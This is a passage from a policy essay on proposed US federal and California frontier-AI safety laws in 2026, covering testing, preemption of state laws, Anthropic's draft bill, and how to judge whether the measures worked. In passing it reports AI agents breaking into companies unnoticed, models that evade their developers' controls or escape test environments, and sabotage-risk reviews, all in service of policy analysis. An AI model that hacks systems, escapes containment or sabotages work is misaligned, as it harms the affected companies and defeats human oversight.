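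A senator could check a bill for the letter's three safeguards, but the letter does not say how to judge the law's results. If Congress passed everything the groups asked for, they might look for fewer break-ins by AI models, fewer injured teenagers, or a dangerous model that never reached the public. Leaving this open must have made it easier to collect signatures, but it also means that the Future of Life Institute and Common Sense Media could get the law they both wanted and then disagree about whether it worked.

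### Five proposals for binding rules

By December 2026 three serious bills on frontier AI were before members of Congress, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They were a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Anthropic had also circulated a draft bill of its own, which Politico published on 16 October, and California officials had released recommendations for the state on 18 November. The five proposals differ on most of the points that the disclosure laws had avoided:

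| Proposal | Who would set safety standards | Who would test models | When the government could stop a model | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Nobody; it has no binding federal standards | Independent organizations | If the model is dangerous | Stronger ones survive |
| MONITOR Act | A federal regulator | Independent organizations | Before release, by withholding approval | Stronger ones survive |
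| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The federal government | Government staff inside the companies | If the model seems unacceptably dangerous | Stronger ones survive |
| Anthropic's draft | Nobody in government | Evaluators who certify themselves | If a court finds an imminent risk of very large harm | Laws on frontier AI are overridden |
| California's recommendations | The state | Auditors with a state license | In an emergency | Would strengthen California's own |

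### Who sets the standards

The White House chose the least binding arrangement, a voluntary accord. Six companies signed it in September and promised to accept outside auditors, and in December the administration's AI task force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire them. This met part of the letter's demand for independent evaluation, but a company that ignored its auditor would not be breaking the law. Supporters of American competitiveness could accept auditors on these terms more easily than a regulator. According to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026), Trump still wanted to speed up AI development because of China and had called the appeals for a slowdown a "conspiracy."

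The SAFE AI Act is much stricter. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The bill would make developers liable when their models took unintended actions against other people, restoring some of the liability that California had given up after SB 1047. It would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing center, limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities and require a certain amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. CAISI, which the commerce secretary had given the job of promoting American dominance in AI standards in 2025, might then also tell American companies to slow down.

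That would suit many people who fear catastrophe, but it directly conflicts with the aim of those who want to stay as far ahead of China as possible. Both groups had been able to support testing as long as nobody specified what the government should do with a bad result. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the act's other measures would not start for 18 months.

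The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues consider this a formal version of what the Trump administration was already doing. If so, a company that disliked secret criteria might even prefer a licensing law with published criteria and a right to appeal.

When companies choose their own testers, people worry that the testers won't be frank. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them (Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, 2026). METR examines those laboratories itself, which makes this testimony more convincing than the same complaint from a rival or a critic. Government staff would feel less of that pressure, but the government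 would first have to find enough qualified people.

### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

The dispute over state laws began with the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would have overridden for three years any state laws specifically about developing AI models. The draft also covered other topics, including government testing and AI-related layoffs.

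Because the bill covered so much, many groups objected to some part of it. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) found opposition from industry, civil society and labor. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless the part about state laws changed. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another group that later signed the Senate letter, also liked the draft's attention to loss of control but opposed its override of state laws.

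In July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the part on frontier AI as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that this took only seven weeks, which is fast for Congress. In one sentence that Ripon Advance quotes, Obernolte said the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk, give developers clear rules and keep the United States ahead in AI. The bill would still override state laws.

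The children's groups signed the demand that states remain free to make their own laws, even though the override exempted child-safety laws. They may have doubted that the exemption would hold, or they may have been supporting their allies.

By December, none of the three bills in Congress overrode stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable political shift. Obernolte was no longer a formal sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, though Trahan was still talking to him. This fits the idea that the original bill traded federal oversight for relief from state laws, and that removing the relief gave Obernolte less reason to stay. He may have had other reasons too, since Trahan changed more than one part of the bill. The SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, Representative Celeste Maloy, so some bipartisan support is possible without an override.

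### How much harm, and how soon

Like the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft relied on outside evaluators, but it strictly limited what the government could do after an evaluation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the Commerce Department.

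The figures match those in California's SB 53, where they help define the risks that a developer must write about. In Anthropic's draft, they would determine when the government could intervene. Suppose evaluators find that a model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, but nobody has yet tried to use it that way. Under SB 53, a developer should plainly address this risk in its published framework. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge might say that the risk is not imminent until someone starts work on the virus, when it could be too late to stop them.

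To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to make its case in federal court. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model might hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry," noted that the draft did not also tell the court to consider how the public might suffer if the model stayed available.

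Another critic, Bullock, expected evaluators to compete by offering cheap, lenient audits, since they could certify themselves. The draft did not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. It would also have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing, thought a federal law replacing state laws should at least create a system that could change over time. But Hashim thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its rules on company security and on dealing with models that escape containment.

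Hashim thinks Anthropic was trying to protect itself from a capricious administration. The company had some reason to worry, because the Commerce Department had forced it to withdraw its two best models in June. Requiring officials to explain themselves to a judge is a reasonable protection against abuse of power. But the need for protection does not explain why evaluators should certify themselves, or why the department should be unable to set standards in the ordinary way.

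As with New York City's hiring law, some of the sharpest critics shared the stated aim. Anthropic and Encode both say they want to prevent catastrophes, and both had supported SB 53. They could agree on disclosure without deciding whether they feared a government that acts too readily more than one that cannot act in time.

Anthropic first defended the draft. A spokesperson said it represented the company's published policy framework and that "these are sensible policies." After further criticism, Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, said it had shared the text with a few congressional offices and that the text did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He said some ideas, such as those about slowing AI development, were too new to put into legal language. He admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

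Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that Cimino was offering to fix details without acknowledging the main problem. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in December. He acknowledged mistakes and said that his team had gone beyond its task and that he had not read the text himself, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

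### California returns to what it vetoed

Two days after the Senate letter, Newsom ordered state agencies to study stricter rules. His order cites attempts to use AI to make biological weapons and AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases unnoticed for months. It also says that California has 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies. The agencies were to consider placing independent evaluators inside the laboratories, having outsiders verify the companies' safety documents, requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, and widening the definition of incidents companies must report. Kuang notes that Newsom had vetoed some of these ideas in 2024.

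The recommendations followed in November. The state, rather than the companies, would set minimum safety standards, and independent testers would examine models during training and before and after release. Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost explains that this power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. Developers of large systems would have to show that they could shut down their models.

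California would license auditors and could revoke the license of any that lacked independence or skill. Officials might also assign auditors to companies, which would address the pressure Saurous described. Companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident, and contractors would regain the whistleblower protection they lost while SB 53 was going through the legislature. A surcharge on auditors' fees would help pay for CalCompute, which still needed money more than a year after the legislature approved it.

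The recommendations on automated research go beyond anything in SB 1047. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state could limit the use of AI to design its own successors. The power to set such limits directly addresses the fear of losing control of AI, but it could also slow the companies praised in Newsom's order.

California Governor Newsom says the minimum standards would apply to all AI companies. SB 53 deliberately spared smaller companies, so some of its supporters may object unless the standards for those companies are light. Newsom urged Congress to adopt the framework or treat it as a minimum for federal law. His successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to act on the recommendations in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Becerra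 wanted to put incident reporting and a real shutdown power into law. Anthropic welcomed the discussion of independent evaluation, which is much less than endorsing the whole plan.

In October, Johnson (2026) reported in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that lawmakers were still learning about the problems of relying on outside evaluators. Newsom had just signed laws to certify them and to regulate AI auditors, but California had until May 2027 to publish the certification criteria. For a while, the state may not have enough qualified people to meet the demand for independent testing.

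### Was disclosure a first step or a delay?

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* makes the case for disclosure by describing a dilemma. If legislators act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for better evidence, people may get hurt. A disclosure law is supposed to supply that evidence. The argument does not treat disclosure as sufficient. It calls SB 53 "a critical first step" and expects stronger measures to follow. (One of the authors, Tino Cuéllar, later joined Anthropic as its chief global affairs officer.)

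California's later plans partly support this view. Newsom asked how outsiders could verify the safety frameworks and transparency reports that SB 53 already requires companies to file, and without that law there would have been much less to verify. The law also gave New York and Illinois something to copy.

The evidence that changed Newsom's mind came from victims and companies that disclosed the break-ins of 2026, not from SB 53's reporting system. California's emergency office said that the OpenAI attack did not qualify for a report. Public disclosure was very useful in 2026, but SB 53 contributed little to it.

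Critics of the narrower law can also argue that it cost time. SB 1047 would have required developers to have a way to shut down their models and, from January 2026, to undergo yearly audits. That date was several months before most of the break-ins came to light. Late in 2026, California was still discussing how to require both measures. It is hard to say how much they would have helped. Several break-ins went unnoticed for months, and developers would not have used a shutdown switch for incidents they didn't know about. An auditor might have found the faulty test environments, or might have checked only the company's paperwork.

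Any delay began with Newsom's 2024 veto of a stronger bill, not with SB 53. He gave no sign in 2025 that he would sign a similar bill, so the realistic alternative to SB 53 was probably no law at all. SB 53 did not satisfy everyone who had wanted more. Less than a year after Newsom signed it, two of its sponsors were asking Congress for binding standards.

The stronger complaint about SB 53 is that companies could use a modest state law as the model for a national limit. Anthropic's draft borrowed California's definition of catastrophic harm and would have overridden California's law and those of New York and Illinois. If Congress had passed the draft as written, only Congress could have made the rules stricter, and the states could not have taken the second step that defenders of disclosure had promised.

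## Do these agreements survive new evidence?

Two of SB 53's sponsors turned to Congress for stricter rules, although neither their aim nor the law had changed. Disclosure alone had looked like the best they could get, but the break-ins of 2026 made a stronger law seem possible.

### When a party leaves

A party has reason to support a measure while it expects more from that measure, judged by its own aim, than from its best alternative:

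expected value of the measure > expected value of the best alternative

A party's alternative to an agreed measure might be no rule at all, a stricter rule, or a campaign for a different law. A party can lose interest in a measure that works just as it hoped if a better alternative becomes possible.

Under a hypothetical law, government staff test the most powerful models before release. In the law's first year, they discover that a new American model can help a beginner make a dangerous virus, and the release is delayed five months while the company fixes the problem. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 10. Each party scores by its own aim, so scores are comparable only within a row.

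| Party's aim | Best alternative | Before: law / alternative | After: law / alternative | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing catastrophes | Holding out for a licensing law | 6 / 4 | 9 / 5 | More committed |
| Reducing present harms | Campaigning for a law on chatbots | 5 / 4 | 5 / 4 | No change |
| National competitiveness | Voluntary tests | 5 / 3 | 2 / 3 | Leaves |

People who fear catastrophe have seen the law catch the danger they feared, while those who want to stay ahead of China have seen it delay an American company by five months. People concerned with present harms have learned nothing about whether the law helps with those harms.

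A more alarming discovery could make the first party leave too. If it made Congress ready to pass a licensing law, the value of that alternative to the party might rise from 4 to 10, and the party would drop the testing law to pursue licensing.

Outsiders can see who supports a law but not by what margin. The party concerned with present harms prefers the testing law by a single point, yet its signature on a joint letter would look as firm as anyone else's. (The model leaves out loyalty to allies and the labor of building a new coalition, which may keep people from leaving as soon as the scores change.)

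### The measure, the danger and the other parties

These scores can change with new evidence about the measure, how likely each harm is, or what the other parties really want. Evidence about the measure might show, for example, whether training compute is still a good proxy for what a model can do.

If new evidence shows flaws in a safety measure, its supporters will probably agree to repair it, since they all want it to work. Evidence about the danger itself is more likely to divide them, because it can make the same rule seem too weak to some and needlessly burdensome to others.

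The first expectation fits the AI cases fairly well. Legislators proposed a lower compute threshold after Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models fell below California's. New York City's consumer department promised to enforce the hiring law better after the state Comptroller found that most test complaints never reached the department. OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53 after its models' attack on Hugging Face turned out not to be reportable.

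Someone must have the power to revise an agreed measure when new evidence shows it needs repair. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that SB 53 has no adequate process for updates. ARI wanted a federal law that would let agencies start a formal standard-setting process and hold companies to the resulting standards.

The second expectation fits the cases less well than the first. It fits the fight over federal law, where the break-ins convinced many people that disclosure was not enough, and they began arguing about what to add. It may also fit the test ban, if I. F. Stone was right that parents stopped campaigning once the fallout declined. It does not fit the joint essay by the rival forecasters, whose shared policies made as much sense after their shared prediction about scientific discovery had failed in mathematics. It only partly fits government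 testing. Mythos Preview's skill at hacking led Scott Bessent and Steve Bannon to favor action, though their worries differed, while David Sacks objected. Britain and the United States renamed their testing institutes in 2025 because political priorities had changed, not because of new evidence.

Evidence of danger seems to bring parties together when the same danger threatens several aims. A model that breaks into companies alarms people who fear losing control of AI, people who worry about fraud, and officials who worry about foreign hackers. They can all support reporting such break-ins, but they divide when the next step would damage one party's aim. For example, a limit on the pace of AI development would set back people trying to outrun China.

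When Anthropic published its draft bill, campaigners learned what sort of federal law the company was prepared to propose, but nothing new about AI or audits. Such evidence about another party matters most when a measure is vague. If Encode supports "independent audits" and then discovers that an ally would let auditors certify themselves, Encode should expect less from the measure than before.

### Dworkin's objection and Sunstein's reply

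Even revising a safety measure can reopen the disagreement about its purpose. Everyone may accept that a compute threshold has stopped working and still disagree about whether to raise or lower it, because they never agreed on what it was for. Ronald Dworkin's objection to reasoning without theory applies directly here.

In *Law's Empire* (1986), Dworkin imagined an ideal judge called Hercules, who works out a comprehensive theory of each area of law and decides every case by it. Real judges lack the time, but Dworkin thought Hercules revealed the hidden structure of what they do.

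In the 1994 lecture, Sunstein sets out how a defender of Hercules might argue. A judge who says a new case is like an old one needs a principle to tell which similarities count. That principle might fit those two cases but clash with the rest of the law, or it might be morally indefensible. To find out, the judge has to test it against many other cases, and a good judge who keeps doing this will move toward a general theory. By this argument, people who agreed only on the old result have nothing to guide them in a new case.

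Two of Sunstein's own examples show how serious the difficulty is. In one, a court had to decide whether a law against selling babies also forbade paying a surrogate mother. The majority thought surrogacy was different, partly because the child would not exist without the contract. The dissenters thought it carried the same dangers. In the other, the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a man who traded a gun for cocaine had "used" a firearm in a drug deal. The majority said yes, because the trade put a gun into the hands of criminals. Justice Antonin Scalia said no, because the man had not used it as a weapon. In both cases the judges compared the new situation with obvious ones, without any grand theory, and still disagreed.

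Sunstein replies that even a judge with as much time as Hercules would have reasons to leave theory out, such as respect for other people's convictions and openness to new facts. A judge who insisted on complete coherence would also have to throw out many settled decisions that people rely on. Sunstein also argues that coherence doesn't make a court's power legitimate, because legitimacy depends on a wider set of democratic institutions. He grants that judges must sometimes reason more abstractly to decide a case justly, or to decide it at all. But if a criminal law might not cover a new situation that the legislature never considered, he would have the court leave the situation alone until the legislature considers it.

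This answer works well for courts but less well for AI policy. Sunstein concedes that analogies may settle less outside the law, where there are no binding precedents to reason from. Leaving hard cases to the legislature also helps less when legislators are the ones who left the purpose open. If California's legislators have to decide what SB 53's threshold is for, they cannot pass the question to anyone else.

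Dworkin's standard would have been worse in practice, though. SB 53 would probably not exist if its backers had needed to agree on a theory of AI risk before acting.

Lawmakers could take a position between these two by attaching a reason to each number they choose. Sunstein's agreements normally include a modest, low-level reason along with the result. They might write into a law, for example, that its threshold is meant to cover any model that could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. People could accept that reason without agreeing about human extinction, and a later legislature would know which way to move the threshold. Some people who had liked the number for other reasons might refuse to sign, but their allies would learn this before having to depend on them.

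### How one event can push two groups apart

Two groups can disagree more after seeing the same evidence, even if both reason well. In an experiment by Plous (1991), supporters and opponents of nuclear power read identical descriptions of a real breakdown that had ended safely. The supporters became surer that nuclear power was safe, and the opponents became surer that it was not. Psychologists call this belief polarization and have often treated it as irrational. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, showed that it can follow from the ordinary rules of probability.

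In the simplest case, two people who agree on how likely the evidence would be under each answer to a question must shift their views in the same direction when they see it. Their views can shift in opposite directions when the meaning of the evidence also depends on a second question on which they disagree.

An example with invented numbers shows how. An AI company announces that one of its agents got out of a test environment and that staff stopped it before it did any harm. Both groups want to know whether the company's safeguards are adequate. The second question is whether small escapes are normal even in well-run laboratories. The groups agree on how likely such an announcement would be in each situation:

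| | Safeguards are adequate | Safeguards are inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| Small escapes are normal in well-run laboratories | 60% | 20% |
| Well-run laboratories have hardly any escapes | 20% | 60% |

If small escapes are normal, a harmless one suggests the safeguards work, because escapes would end badly more often if the safeguards were weak. But if well-run laboratories rarely have escapes, even a harmless one is a bad sign.

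The confident group begins 60 percent sure that the safeguards are adequate and 90 percent sure that small escapes are normal. For this group, the chance of the announcement is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56 if the safeguards are adequate, and 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24 if they are not. By Bayes' rule, its new confidence in the safeguards is

(0.60 × 0.56) / (0.60 × 0.56 + 0.40 × 0.24) ≈ 0.78

The worried group begins only 40 percent sure that the safeguards are adequate, and 10 percent sure that small escapes are normal. For this group the 0.56 and the 0.24 change places:

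(0.40 × 0.24) / (0.40 × 0.24 + 0.60 × 0.56) ≈ 0.22

They were 20 percentage points apart before the announcement and are 56 points apart after it, and neither group has made a mistake.

Jern and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the nuclear experiment but do not claim to know that the participants reasoned this way. They also generated random probabilities for three simple networks of questions and evidence. Beliefs moved apart in about 5 to 12 percent of trials, so this divergence is uncommon but doesn't require specially chosen probabilities.

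Distrust of researchers can have the same effect. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies with opposite results, and both groups became more convinced of their own views. Jern and colleagues point out that a reader who thinks most experts are biased against their view has a reason to attribute the unwelcome study to that bias. Someone who thinks AI companies shape the research on AI could dismiss a reassuring study in the same way. *Rational Irrationality* fits such models to real changes in beliefs about climate change to look for the factors behind polarization.

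In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, the philosopher Dorst points out a limit of this account. People can often predict which way their opinions will drift, for example after moving to a new city or joining a new profession. A standard Bayesian cannot do that, because anyone who expects to be more confident tomorrow should be more confident already.

The confident group in the example therefore has to accept some risk of bad news. If a year goes by without the announcement, its confidence in the safeguards should fall from 60 to about 46 percent, while the worried group's should rise from 40 to about 54. In real life, a group like the first might well find a quiet year reassuring too. If people become surer of their opinion whatever happens, the example does not explain their behavior. (Dorst's *Rational Polarization* argues that even predictable polarization can be rational, but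 only by giving up the standard Bayesian assumptions.)

Two groups can become more divided about the danger and still agree on a measure. After the announcement, the confident group might value incident reports because they show safeguards working, and the worried group because they show how often agents escape. Both could support a reporting law more strongly than before, but they would disagree much more about whether the company should stop its research.

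### Should every party back measures that produce evidence?

According to a popular argument, people should support measures such as reporting laws whatever they expect from AI, because if nobody knows how dangerous AI is, everyone has something to gain from finding out. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* treats SB 53 as a law of this kind, and expects California to go on to strengthen its system for evaluating models and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

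People have also used the lack of evidence as a reason to do nothing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives examples involving more than one party. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Jacob Helberg, an adviser on technology and geopolitics, made a similar argument about discrimination by AI. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries had used similar arguments to delay regulation for decades.

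Casper and colleagues add that the existing evidence is lopsided. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Harms that are easy to measure get more attention, so developers train models not to make openly bigoted statements while subtler bias persists. There is also no data on disasters that have never happened. The space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, had flown nine successful missions before it exploded.

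*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues, argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy." Casper and colleagues made this article their main target. They found its recommendations too vague and reported that five of the 17 had company ties that the article did not disclose.

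Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is the first kind of rule and a nutrition label requirement is the second. Ignorance about an ingredient may be a good reason to delay a ban, but it is a reason to require labels now. Casper and colleagues list 15 measures of the second kind for AI, including model registration, outside risk assessments and incident reports. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States had fully adopted one.

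They can also use the distinction to defend compute thresholds. A rough proxy is good enough for deciding who must register a model, because a mistake only means a little paperwork for some company. Deciding who may release a model would require a much better proxy.

By July 2025 the two sides were close. Bommasani's group, with three new members, now warned that industries had used uncertainty to block regulation, and listed several of its members' ties to companies. It asked governments to make AI companies disclose more about their safety practices, to monitor harm after release, and to protect independent researchers from legal action. It remained warier of compute thresholds. Two of the new members later helped write *Trust but Verify*, so the similarity between its proposals and the group's is less impressive than if they had been written independently.

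Still, some parties may have no reason to back these measures. In the model above, a party gains from new evidence only if it expects the result to serve its aim. A company might reasonably expect disclosure to bring lawsuits and stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that if this happens, it will be because the information persuaded people, and that a democracy should not be shielded from information about what it consumes. That is a good reason for legislators to require disclosure, but it won't make a company that expects to lose from disclosure more willing to support it.

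Companies can also avoid creating the evidence. Lawyers commonly advise them not to write down dangers that could later come up in court. Casper and colleagues therefore want to require documentation and let courts compare a company's records with those of its competitors, so that careless companies look worse than careful ones. None of the seven governments in their survey let courts make this comparison.

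Someone also has to choose which evidence to collect. Casper and colleagues call their 15 measures "risk-agnostic," meaning that the measures favor no particular view of what the danger is. But no law can require every kind of evidence. SB 53 focuses on catastrophic risks, so it could go years without producing anything useful to people who worry about discriminatory hiring software.

The confident and worried groups would still read some of the new evidence in opposite ways. Bommasani and colleagues suggested a partial remedy in 2025, which is to agree in advance on what the government will do if a particular finding appears. People can agree on the response even if they disagree about whether or when the finding will appear. The confident group seems to give up little by accepting a rule they expect never to take effect, while the worried group expects the rule to take effect when they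 need it.

In early 2025, for instance, the parties might have agreed that any model able to take over the British institute's simulated company network in more than half its attempts must get stronger safeguards before release. A skeptic who thought this was many years away could have signed without much concern. In spring 2026 a newer version of Mythos Preview did it in six attempts out of ten. The skeptic might then have objected, correctly, that the simulated network was undefended. The rule would have held only if the parties had dealt with that objection before they knew the result.

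## Can anyone tell whether the measures worked?

People can agree in advance on how to respond to a single test result, such as a model taking over a simulated network. Judging whether a whole measure worked is harder, partly because there are several things to look at. Compliance means people did what the rule requires, such as hiring an auditor or filing a report. An intermediate result is a useful step along the way, such as an auditor finding a flaw and the company fixing it. The final outcome is what a party wanted from the beginning, such as fewer injuries.

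Complying with a measure does not guarantee a good outcome. An employer in New York City can post a bias audit every year without anyone learning whether its hiring has become fairer. The nuclear test ban was unusual because scientists could directly measure the outcome, which was the level of fallout.

One disclosure in Anthropic's August 2026 assessment of its own models' dangers shows the difference between compliance, an intermediate result and an outcome. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters that stop Claude models from helping with biological weapons did not run on chats with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic complied with its own safety policy by publishing the assessment. Closing the gap in filtering was an intermediate result. The outcome is whether anyone got help with a weapon during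 the gap, which the number of unfiltered chats doesn't measure. The duty to publish may have had no part in the fix, because the gap ended four months before the assessment came out.

### What each party would need to know

Each party has its own success criterion for each measure, and needs different data to apply it:

| Measure | Aim | Success criterion | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Preventing catastrophes | Testers find dangerous abilities before release, and developers act on the findings | Test results, what developers changed, and dangers that the tests missed |
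| Testing | Reducing present harms | Tested products hurt fewer people | Injury rates among users of tested and untested products |
| Testing | National competitiveness | Customers trust the country's models, and testing hardly delays them | Sales, length of delays, and how far rivals trail |
| Compute threshold | Preventing catastrophes | No dangerous model escapes the rules | Capability tests on a sample of models below the threshold |
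| Compute threshold | Reducing present harms | The rules cover the products that hurt people | Training compute of the models involved in known injuries |
| Compute threshold | National competitiveness | Small companies stay exempt, and leading ones keep their pace | Number of exempt companies and the cost of compliance |
| Incident reporting | Preventing catastrophes | A failure at one company helps others avoid the same failure | Detailed reports, including near misses, and what other developers changed |
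| Incident reporting | Reducing present harms | Injuries become rarer | Number of reports and the share of injuries that people report |
| Incident reporting | National competitiveness | Officials hear about stolen models in time to respond | Attempted thefts and how long companies took to notice them |

Some of these criteria conflict, since fixing a dangerous ability can delay a release. Companies also hold much of the data, including compliance costs and records of near misses.

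Even with all the data in the table, someone would still have to work out what would have happened without the measure. This is hard in a different way for each aim.

### Three hundred years without a catastrophe

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe would be 2 percent a year without some measure, and the measure halves it to 1 percent. (The numbers are invented, and both rates stay constant.) The chance of T years passing without a catastrophe is then e^(−0.02T) without the measure and e^(−0.01T) with it. The ratio between them shows how strongly a quiet period favors the lower rate:

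e^(−0.01T) / e^(−0.02T) = e^(0.01T)

After ten quiet years the ratio is only about 1.1, which is hardly any evidence. A quiet decade was likely either way, with a probability of 82 percent without the measure and 90 percent with it. For the evidence to favor the lower rate by 20 to 1, the quiet period would have to last ln 20 / 0.01, or about 300 years. Even if the measure cut the risk by nine-tenths, from 2 percent a year to 0.2 percent, it would take about 166 years.

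A catastrophe would not settle the question either. One in the first few years would favor the higher rate by only about 2 to 1, so people could easily blame a measure that had been doing a lot of good.

The real rate is also unlikely to stay constant. If better models double the yearly risk while a measure halves it, the risk stays the same, and nobody will see the measure's effect.

Near misses are more informative because there are more of them. If a measure reduced them from 20 a year to 10, and they occurred independently of one another, a single year with 10 near misses would be about 21 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one. But near misses help only if they have the same causes as catastrophes and if companies keep looking for them equally hard, since a company that stopped searching its records would also report fewer.

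Experts sometimes treat a period without major incidents as evidence of safety. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of sabotage, and accepted it partly because several weeks of public use had brought no major incident. A few weeks of heavy use should reveal a model that misbehaves often, but they provide very little evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. Someone also has to notice the incidents, and at the time of the review Anthropic had not yet discovered the break-in of that January.

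### Fewer injuries and more reports

Injuries from AI products are common enough to count, but the count depends on how often people report them. Suppose there are 100 serious injuries in a year and people report 10 percent of them, which makes 10 reports. A new law then makes the products safer and reporting easier. The next year there are 60 injuries and people report 40 percent, which makes 24 reports. Harm has fallen by 40 percent, but reports have more than doubled, so anyone who saw only the reports would think the law had failed.

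An official can avoid this mistake by estimating the share of injuries that people report, either by surveying a random sample of users or by comparing the reports with a separate list. If hospitals recorded 30 of the injuries, and 12 of those also appear among the reports, then people seem to report 12 / 30, or 40 percent, so the 24 reports imply about 24 / 0.4 = 60 injuries. The comparison works only if the two lists are independent. If hospitals encourage their patients to file reports, the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too small.

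A real fall from 100 injuries to 60 could still have other causes. Developers might have improved their products without a law, or teenagers might have lost interest in chatbots. A teenager's breakdown is also harder to trace to a chatbot than strontium-90 in milk is to a bomb, because the teenager may have had other troubles.

### How far behind are the rivals?

People who want their country to stay ahead can at least measure the lead. One way is to measure how long open-weight models take to match the best American models, since many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open model's score on a general capability index and looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. By this measure, on 3 December 2026 the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American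 open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other estimates differ. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general capabilities since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities alone. Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier found a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for previous open models. Estimates also depend on the test used. An older comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

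All these estimates can be right, because they measure different things. But nobody can tell what caused a gap from its size. A gap might be smaller because Chinese laboratories had better ideas, got more chips or trained on the outputs of American models, or because safety rules slowed American companies down.

The gap can change even when nothing has happened in any laboratory. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. It was 93 days behind in December only because 29 more days had passed. Kimi had matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released at the start of September. If a government review had delayed that release by 30 days, the gap on 4 November would have been 34 days, even though both models would have been just as good. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a Chinese company may be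 keeping a stronger model private too.

To credit or blame a testing law for the gap, an official would need to compare developers subject to the law with similar ones who were not. The leading American developers all face much the same rules at the same time, so there is no good comparison group.

A lag is also a poor measure of how much damage a model can do. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment with GLM-5.3, the model that was half a year behind. The model took security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases.

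### Scoring companies on their promises

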